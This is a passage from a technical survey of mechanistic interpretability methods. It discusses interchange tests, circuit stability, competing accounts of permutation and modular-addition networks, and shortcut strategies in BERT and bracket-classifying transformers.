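The interchange test was much stricter and rejected 52 of the 56 formulas. All 12 mappings that passed put "both" or its negation on $n_2$, which supports the labellings of $n_2$ as "not both". The 12 mappings amount to only six, because the four remaining formulas form two pairs whose mappings use the same neurons and differ only in which values are labelled 1. For example, a mapping for "not both, and at least one" stores "not both" in $n_2$ and "at least one" in $n_3$, while the matching one for "not (both or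 neither)" stores "both" in $n_2$ and "neither" in $n_3$.

Those six still differ because the network's information about "at least one" can be assigned to $n_1$ or to $n_3$, and both assignments pass with perfect accuracy. An interchange test can therefore narrow the choice a great deal without determining where a step takes place.

### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

For an interchange test, most researchers use a linear map between a network's internal values and an algorithm's variables, so that each variable corresponds to one or more directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's values. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that solves it, with perfect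 interchange accuracy, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can, or images whose pixels take a limited set of values.
- Different inputs still produce different internal values at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
- At every layer, there are always internal values that would lead to any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
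- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely maps different inputs to different internal states, if we ignore rounding.

The proof turns the map into a lookup table. The direct network from the previous section stores $h_1=2x_1$ and $h_2=2x_2$, and outputs $h_1$. If both features are 0 or 1, a roundabout algorithm can do the same task. It first records $P$, which is 1 if the features differ and 0 if they are equal. It then outputs $2x_2$ if $P=0$ and $2(1-x_2)$ if $P=1$. The result is always $2x_1$, but the direct network never compares the features.

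To make the network pass anyway, we give each of its four ordinary internal states two codes, one for $P$ and one for everything else, either of which identifies the input. An interchange intervention combines the code for $P$ from one input with the other code from another. With (1,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, the algorithm returns 0. The resulting pair of codes never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can assign it to any unused state that outputs 0, such as $h_1=0$ and $h_2=7$. There are always more unused states because $h_2$ doesn't affect the output. Twelve such assignments are enough for a perfect score on all 16 tests.

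A linear map cannot do this. With (1,1) as the base, the algorithm requires the output to fall by 2 when the source is either (1,0) or (0,1). Under a linear map these effects add, so the source (0,0) would lower the output by 4, whereas the algorithm requires no change.

The table shows which accounts pass for the two networks that compute $2x_1$, according to the maps we allow.

| Map allowed | Direct network, stores $2x_1$ | Direct network, stores $P$ | Sum-and-difference network, stores $2x_1$ | Sum-and-difference network, stores $P$ |
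|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| One direction | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Any reversible map | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Trained and untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and tested them on new cases. Their first task was the two matching pairs task from the previous section, with vectors instead of shapes. In a trained network, interchange accuracy was close to perfect in every layer with a non-linear map, but fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps. Judging by the linear maps alone, one might conclude that the network no longer holds the intermediate results in that layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

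They then used Pythia, a family of language models, to complete sentences with the right person's name. The algorithm they tested uses the order in which the names appear. Of the four model sizes, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm still scored perfectly on untrained models of all four sizes. With an eight-layer map, its score on the largest model was close to perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. In these cases, the map must have supplied much of the computation.

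When the test sentences used only names that were new to the map, the map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. A linear map also did fairly well on the trained model. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names. This is good evidence that testing on new material can reveal when a map is doing the computation itself, although it comes from one task and one algorithm.

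Some maps were also too hard to learn. For the matching task, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first vector and does everything else in one step. Its score stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map. When they used only 1,000 training examples, the map scored over 99% on those same examples, so it could memorise a small set but not the full one. A low score may therefore mean the map was too small, not that the algorithm is wrong.

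### Circuits change with the data and the settings

Language models are too large for a full search, so researchers keep the connections with the largest patching effects, averaged over a dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the resulting circuit as an estimate that could have differed with other data or settings.

A connection's effect varies between inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the average. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

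To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues redrew each dataset 100 times, sampling with replacement, and repeated the whole search. They measured the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Across three models and three tasks, circuits found on resampled data had an average overlap score of 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections with that score would share about 14. The score was 0.790 for new datasets from the same source and 0.799 for reworded prompts. The higher score for new datasets is puzzling if resampling is supposed to imitate new data. Resampled sets contain repeated cases, which may make the circuits look less stable than they are.

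Changing the method made a larger difference. One example is the search, in a version of Llama 3.2, for the circuit that completes a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave one of 28. Their similarity was 0.086, which means they shared three connections. Both circuits differed from the full model's answers in about 20% of cases, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

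The lowest reported similarity, 0.071, is weaker evidence. It comes from the name task, where the two circuits shared one connection. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model in more than two thirds of cases, so the difference between them does not show that the model has two good explanations.

For GPT-2 Small, the similarity scores sometimes formed several peaks, as they would if the circuits fell into a few groups. This resembles basins, except that the model stays fixed and only the data used to explain it changes. Méloux and colleagues point out that a few connections close to the cut-off could also produce such peaks. They also note that the instability as a whole could come from several equally valid circuits or from small-sample noise, which more data would reduce.

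One tentative standard that has been proposed is to call a circuit stable only if the average similarity over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. An analyst who compares circuits from two basins needs this average for each model. If one model's circuits differ from each other as much as from the other model's circuits, she learns nothing about the basins from the comparison.

### Which restrictions help?

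Linear maps are the most common restriction. They rule out lookup tables, and in the Pythia experiments their scores followed the model's performance more closely than the non-linear scores did. But a network that stores a variable non-linearly would fail a test that allows only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the same dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive and others think they are too restrictive. It reports that small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, but it reports no known example of a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model.

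Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage stronger. They cite, for example, a language model that represents the days of the week on a circle, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts this representation as a linear feature with several dimensions. A linear map that covers two dimensions can capture a circle, so the disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe the variable they want is stored linearly.

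More interventions also help, as the patch to $n_1$ shows. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's states and give causal reasons for leaving out any component. But extra interventions help only if the researcher fixes the map before seeing the results. The theorem covers every interchange intervention with values from real inputs, including those on several variables at once, so a researcher who can adjust the map afterwards can always make it fit.

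Preferring the simplest account does not always leave a single explanation. In the logic networks, sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different account because it has one more node. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Even without such a rule, researchers can learn something by reporting accuracy for maps of increasing size. In the largest Pythia model, for example, maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only late in training.

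Comparing a trained network with an untrained one requires no theory of how networks store information. If an explanation scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence about what training produced. The comparison can't distinguish between two explanations that both pass on the trained network and fail on the untrained one. Logic networks complicate the comparison because some untrained ones compute a gate by chance, and Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for those too.

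Finally, we could accept that one computation has several true descriptions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Like Nanda's proposal to judge explanations by their usefulness, this is reasonable only when the descriptions agree about every case that matters.

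### Real rivals or different wording?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this principle, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" are equivalent, because any neuron that carries "both" also carries "not both" once we swap the labels 0 and 1. The labellings that predict different results for the patch to $n_1$, however, are competing explanations. If two mappings place the same formula in different neurons, they describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it.

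Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use a score called congruity, which does not require a description of either algorithm. To compare two models, they take three steps:

1. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same.
2. They measure how well a linear transformation turns one model's internal values into another's.
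3. They check whether each model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. If it always is, congruity is 0. If it is closer only half the time, the models are indistinguishable by this measure and congruity is 1.

They tested the score on models whose algorithms they knew. Each model decided whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted, and each had 100 implementations with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can therefore reflect how much algorithms differ, not just whether they differ.

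Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the name task. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit and the Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, though models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could itself make their internal values similar. The method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so instability in circuit discovery affects its results too.

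In the running example, comparing internal values would correctly treat the direct and sum-and-difference versions of model A as equivalent, because each network's hidden units are a linear transformation of the other's. But it would also treat the sum-and-difference versions of A, B and C as equivalent, because their hidden units are identical and only the last step, $h_1+k\,h_2$, differs. An analyst should therefore check that two models respond alike to changed inputs before using congruity to call their basins the same.

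### What to declare before comparing basins

The same network can pass or fail according to choices that an analyst could make after seeing the results. If she wants to claim that two basins have different mechanisms, or that one account describes a model correctly, she should record the following before the test:

- **The parts and the map.** She should say whether a variable may correspond to a unit, a direction or a non-linear function, and limit the map's size. If she has no reason to prefer one kind of map, she should test several and report where the verdict changes.
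- **The inputs and interventions.** For models A and B, the inputs must include cases where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. She should also list the patches to single parts and to combinations of parts.
- **The data for fitting and testing the map.** The test cases should contain names, objects or values that the map has not seen, because new sentences with familiar names were not enough to expose the map in the Pythia experiments.
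- **The comparison with untrained networks.** She should fit the same kind of map to networks with random weights and state how much better the trained model must do.
- **The circuit settings.** These include the scoring method, the replacement values, the cut-off and the required similarity under resampling.
- **The rule for calling two accounts the same.** She could ignore swapped labels, for example, but count a different location as a difference if she plans to edit or remove that part of the network.

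Even with these choices fixed, more than one account may pass. The analyst can then claim only what those accounts share. In the second XOR network, for example, she could claim that $n_2$ carries "both" or its negation, but not that $n_3$ rather than $n_1$ supplies "at least one".

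## How have disputes over one network's mechanism been settled?

When several accounts of a network pass the same tests, researchers need a test that some of them fail. The best-documented attempts to find such a test concern networks small enough to run on every possible input. In one case, two teams proposed different algorithms for the same kind of network, and a third team scored an account by how much they could use it to prove about the network's accuracy. In another, networks trained on the same sums seemed to use two different methods, but later work described both as versions of a single method.

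### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects. Suppose three objects stand in a row, $y$ swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2, and $x$ swaps those in positions 2 and 3. The product $xy$ means doing $y$ first and then $x$. It moves the object in position 1 to position 2 and then to position 3. Doing $x$ first would move that object only to position 2, so the order matters. A group is a set with this kind of multiplication in which every element can be undone.

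The disputed networks multiply permutations of five objects. There are 120 of these, which gives 14,400 pairs. For each pair, the network gives a score to all 120 possible products $z$, and the highest score is its answer. Leaving out a constant for each $z$, the score is

$$f(z\mid x,y)=\sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\big]$$

Each hidden neuron $i$ adds a number for the left permutation to a number for the right one. ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero, and the weights $u_i(z)$ turn the result into scores. Researchers can read every number in this formula, so they disagree only about how to interpret them.

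### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. For three objects, we can number the corners of an equilateral triangle and use the 2×2 matrices that rotate or flip it. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

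1. Look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. For each candidate $z$, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes $z$, and add up the diagonal entries. This sum is called the trace.

The trace is 2 if the triangle ends up where it started, 0 if it ends up flipped and −1 if it ends up rotated, so the correct product gets the highest score.

The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely seemed to use two representations. The sign representation records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4×4 matrices. Traces from these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix of $xy$, the loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79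 that would result from giving all 120 answers equal scores.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign, where each matrix is a single number. They proposed that the neurons work with cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the object in position 1 to position 3.

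A neuron could check for this coset by using the values 1, 0 and −1 for the three positions. The right permutation moves the object from position 1 to some intermediate position, and the left permutation moves the object from some intermediate position to position 3. The neuron subtracts the value of the first intermediate position from the value of the second. If the product $xy$ moves the object from 1 to 3, the two intermediate positions are the same and the result is zero. If the neuron fires, the product cannot be in the coset, and the output weights lower the scores of all candidates in the coset. If it doesn't fire, the product may still be outside the coset, because ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so other neurons have to cover those cases.

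The match between scores and traces cannot show which of these accounts is correct. For three objects, the trace is one less than the number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ move to the same place. A network that only counted these objects would therefore produce the same pattern. Stander and colleagues make a more general version of this argument.

Other observations did favour cosets. For over 99.2% of the neurons in 228 networks, the left and right inputs varied less within the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) than overall, and usually they hardly varied within a coset at all. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with about zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups,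 and so often the same representation.

### The same interventions on a different task

Stander and colleagues then made changes to the networks whose effects the coset account predicts. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these changes on networks that add numbers modulo 53, which means subtracting 53 whenever the sum reaches it. Since 53 is prime, the only smaller group inside this one is the trivial group, so the coset account cannot apply. The table gives averages over 128 networks for each task.

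| Change to the network | Prediction from cosets | Five objects: accuracy | Five objects: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.99% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' learned values | Fails | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both | No harm | 100% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of the left only | Fails | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
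| Reverse the sign of the right only | Fails | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | Improves | 100% | $3.7\times10^{-13}$ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise that averages +1 | Does more harm than −1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise that averages −1 | Does less harm than +1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Every prediction held for the permutations, but the changes had the same effects on the networks that add modulo 53, so the table is weak evidence for the coset account in particular.

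According to Stander and colleagues, the matrix account does not predict the improvement with the absolute value. Wu and colleagues explain it without cosets. ReLU can be split into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\tfrac{1}{2}t+\tfrac{1}{2}|t|$$

In their account of these networks, the first part cancels when the neurons are summed, so the output already depends only on $|t|$. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value then roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate. This happens in any network with the same cancellation, whatever else it computes.

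Swapping the inputs was even less informative, because the order of permutations matters and any algorithm for multiplying them should fail when they are swapped. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions of this kind can give strong evidence against an account but weaker evidence for it. A failed prediction would have seriously undermined the coset account.

### A revised account

Wu and colleagues found that the two earlier accounts described different properties of the same neurons. A neuron's numbers for the left and right permutations come from the entries of a representation, as in the matrix account, and are constant on cosets, as in the coset account. Both properties hold because the representation's matrices move a small set of points onto one another. With three objects, these points are the corners of the triangle, and with five objects, they are five evenly spaced points in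 four dimensions.

The earlier accounts also left gaps. The first didn't explain how ReLU could multiply matrices. The second allowed many choices for the values of the positions and for the output weights, and some of those choices would give wrong answers. In the revised account, each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, $b$ and $b'$, and all the neurons share one direction $a$:

$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'} b^{\top}\rho(z)b'\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^{\top}\rho(x)a-a^{\top}\rho(y)b'\big]$$

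For three objects, this gives nine neurons of the kind described above. Each position's value is how far its corner lies along $a$, and we can choose $a$ so that the values are 1, 0 and −1. A neuron that checks for a coset has an output weight of −1 for candidates in that coset and ½ for the others. The table shows the resulting scores and the traces that the matrix account predicts.

| Candidate | Revised account | Trace |
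|---|---|---|
| Correct product | 2 | 2 |
| Two of the three that differ from it by a swap | ½ | 0 |
| The third that differs by a swap | −1 | 0 |
| The two that differ by a rotation | −1 | −1 |

All 36 pairs of permutations produce these six scores, and the correct product always gets the 2.

The example shows how the matrix account could do well in its own tests while misdescribing the computation. The traces account for 80% of the variation in the revised scores. Replacing the scores with the traces would increase the correct answer's lead from 1.5 to 2, so the loss would fall. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the scores that matched the traces, the loss fell by 70%, and they took this as confirmation of their algorithm. But the loss may have fallen only because the traces separate right from wrong answers better than the network's own scores do.

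The revised account also explains a puzzle from the first paper, which was why training reached the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The standard representation needs a set of only five points, and therefore at least 25 neurons, one for each pair, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the order in which training favours them matches the size of their smallest set of points, not the size of their matrices.

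### Scoring an account by what it proves

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Their method, which builds on work by Jason Gross and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
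4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

In the three-object example, the idealised lead is 1.5. If the difference between the real and idealised scores can reduce that lead by at most 1, the real network is certain to give the right answer. If it could reduce the lead by 2, the answer may still be right but isn't guaranteed.

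The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every pair, which requires no account of its mechanism. A good account should give almost the same guarantee with less computation. Under the revised account, the idealised lead is the same for every pair, so step 2 takes a single run. The program also checks the account rather than assuming it is true, so a false account can weaken the guarantee but never make it wrong.

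Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects, with the following results.

| Basis of the proof | Networks | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | All 100 | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | All 100 | 0% | |
| Revised account | All 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Revised account | The 55% without a known departure from it | 91.7% | |

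The proved accuracy averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the failures departed from the account, either because the neurons did not share one direction $a$ or because neurons for some pairs of points were missing. All 100 networks matched the descriptions of single neurons in the two earlier papers, so without the proofs, the researchers might have thought that they understood every network.

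The zero for the coset account does not show that the account is false. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal description into a calculation, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They also had a rival account of their own, so a version written by the coset account's supporters would be a fairer test. But the coset account leaves many weights unspecified, and a proof has to allow for their worst possible values.

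A high score has limits too. The 0.75 seconds excludes the search for each neuron's representation and points, which the researchers ran several times, keeping the version with the best guarantee. They could not prove useful bounds on the loss, which depends on how far the winning answer leads as well as on which answer wins. The account also did worse on other groups, where 48% of networks did not match it for permutations of four objects and 78% did not for the even permutations of five.

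Even where the account succeeds, it explains one trained network at a time. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks from 50 runs of the same training procedure differed in which representations they learned and how many. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand the others.

### The clock and the pizza

The matrix algorithm generalises one that Neel Nanda and colleagues found in networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that changing a network's design could change the algorithm it learned.

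In both algorithms, the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In the clock algorithm, it adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$. In the pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line, or pair of opposite pizza slices. The angle of the midpoint is half the sum, and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, so the network can do this with absolute values and no multiplication.

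With $w$ for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Four sums that equal 4 on a 12-hour clock face show its effect.

| Sum | Clock score for the answer 4 | Pizza score for the answer 4 |
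|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 5 and 11 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Other pairs of opposite numbers have the same midpoint but different sums, so a network with a single pizza circle cannot distinguish these pairs.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight to give each input, with one whose attention was fixed at a constant. They measured two properties:

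- **Gradient symmetry.** In the pizza algorithm, a small change to either number's coordinates has the same effect on the output, because only the midpoint matters. In the clock algorithm, the effects usually differ. The similarity of the effects was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.
- **Distance irrelevance.** This divides the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ by its spread over all pairs. A low value suggests a pizza, because the score then depends mainly on the difference. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

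Both results suggest that the network with constant attention uses the pizza method and the other uses the clock method. Fitting a formula for each method supports the same conclusion. When the researchers kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. If they had tested only the clock formula, 75% would have looked like a reasonable fit.

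The two accounts also imply different results when only one circle is kept: a pizza should fail when the two numbers are nearly opposite on that circle, but a clock should not. The constant-attention network's accuracy did fall to zero at particular differences between the numbers, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of all pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three. Its circles space the numbers differently, so a pair that is opposite on one need not be opposite on another.

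With a single circle, the ordinary-attention network's score for the correct answer varied with the sum $a+b$, which the clock account's formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because the network's final step is imprecise.

They also trained networks with attention between these two extremes. Networks with little attention became pizzas and those with more became clocks, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more attention to become clocks. Some networks may combine the two mechanisms. Most fitted neither description, because only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged their numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

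Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Since 59 is prime, it can't be divided this way exactly, but it can be approximately. In a pizza network from the earlier study, one cluster of neurons gives high scores to answers about 3.93 apart, which is 59 divided by 15. Other clusters use different spacings, and all the clusters together single out one answer. The paper reports the same pattern in a clock network.

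This does not contradict the earlier measurements, because the two networks may combine approximate remainders in the same way but calculate them differently. Whether they have the same mechanism then depends on the criterion for treating two accounts as the same. The shared algorithm may be the better answer to how networks solve this task. But the difference matters to someone who plans to remove parts of a network, because a pizza network reduced to one circle fails on nearly opposite numbers and a clock network does not.

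The finding also weakens the comparison with addition modulo 53. That group has no exact cosets, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the pizza's groups of evenly spaced answers as approximate cosets. If the networks that add modulo 53 use approximate cosets too, it is less surprising that they responded to the interventions as the permutation networks did. The explanation of the absolute-value result still holds, because it depends only on the cancellation.

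### Why these disputes were tractable

The researchers could check every input because there were only 14,400 pairs of permutations and 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59, and they knew the correct answer to each. A computer can also run through the million or so possible inputs to a classifier for tabular data with 20 yes-or-no features. But a classifier that takes 30 measurements, each rounded to one of ten values, has $10^{30}$ possible inputs, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of only ten pieces. For these two, researchers have to rely on samples, which may not include the inputs on which two accounts disagree.

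The clearest results came from interventions for which the rival accounts predicted different outcomes, such as keeping only one circle in a network that might use the clock or the pizza algorithm. Rival attributions for a tabular classifier also predict different effects of changing an input, but they give no comparable predictions about internal changes. For a language model, researchers often have one proposed circuit and no fully specified alternative. They could still repeat an intervention on a small network that they know works differently, as in the comparison with addition modulo 53. If the result is the same, the intervention gives little support to the proposed circuit.

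Proof-based scoring credited a partly correct account and showed which networks that account did not explain. The same approach can work for simple tabular models, even with infinitely many inputs. Suppose a model computes $1.9x_1+0.1x_2$, with both features between 0 and 1. The account "$2x_1$" is never wrong by more than 0.1, while "$2x_2$" can be wrong by as much as 1.9. A line of algebra proves these limits for every input in the range, so the first account is clearly better.

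Researchers cannot yet explain a language model fully enough for such a proof. Wu and colleagues could describe nearly every weight in a network with one hidden layer, whereas a circuit usually covers one behaviour and leaves the rest of the model unexplained. The proof would have to assume the worst about the unexplained parts, which over many layers would probably reduce the guarantee to zero. Faithfulness scores for circuits avoid this problem by averaging over sampled prompts, but they guarantee nothing about other prompts.

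## How can one find out which basin matches the world?

To determine whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ produces the outcome, an analyst needs data from a setting where the two features vary separately, or an experiment that changes one of them in the real world, because tests on the models alone cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Same training, different strategies

Language researchers can build such a setting because grammar determines the right answers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, compared 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained each copy to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

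On new examples from the same source, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second, which is wrong for pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. On those that only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

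Random guessing would score 50%, so even the best copies had learned only part of the grammar. No copy scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" paired with "The student stopped the doctor". All 100 training runs produced the same rule, even though it contradicts English grammar.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the same difference in the weights of these models. We can picture a network as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and its loss as the height of a landscape over that space. To compare two networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

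$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Two networks lie in the same loss basin if the loss doesn't rise along the path between them; otherwise, a barrier separates them. The BERT copies formed two clusters. Those in the larger cluster tended to use sentence structure, and those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. In a similar task about duplicate questions, models near the centre of the shortcut cluster moved further into it as training continued, so more training would not have corrected them.

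*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes grouping models by loss basin as essentially equivalent to grouping them by HANS score. In Juneja and colleagues' own results, however, models near the boundary between clusters behaved in an intermediate way, and the clusters also differed in their accuracy on ordinary examples.

A loss basin is a region of low loss in the space of weights, whereas an explanatory basin is a group of similar attributions. One doesn't imply the other:

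- **One loss basin, two explanatory basins.** Any weighted average of models A and B fits the training data perfectly well, so no barrier separates them. Their attributions are (2,0) and (0,2).
- **Two loss basins, one explanatory basin.** Suppose one hidden unit holds $2x_1$ and has an output weight of 1, while a second unit has only zero weights. Swapping the units leaves every output and attribution unchanged. Halfway between the two versions, however, each unit holds $x_1$ and has an output weight of ½. The output is then $x_1$ instead of $2x_1$, so the loss is higher.

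Newer work has found splits similar to those in BERT. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule, because its brackets don't nest. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

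On 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting, most models followed one rule or the other. A small third group classified strings by the first bracket alone. These models can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, where it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, an attribution computed on ordinary inputs could miss the rule a model follows on unfamiliar ones.

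The seed, the number of layers and the penalty on large weights all affected which rule a model learned. Li and colleagues could also predict the rule from a model's internal parts. In some models, certain attention heads (units that select which parts of the input to combine) marked the places where nesting fails, and those models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But when the researchers removed such heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule. The heads predicted the rule but didn't carry it out, so a test that measured only their causal effects would have led to the wrong prediction.

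Models trained from different seeds can differ internally and still use the same strategy. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that copies of a small language model learned to interpret ambiguous words in much the same way, although the key attention heads were in different layers. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), by contrast, small attention models learned the general rule with some seeds but kept relying on a shortcut with others.

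### Images from other hospitals

According to *Position* (2026), an account of a real mechanism should still predict behaviour when researchers change the data in a way that keeps the mechanism but breaks rival shortcuts. HANS was designed to provide such data, and in medicine, data from another hospital may happen to provide it.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee tested this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, several teams had reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken the images of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so anything that revealed an image's source also revealed the diagnosis.

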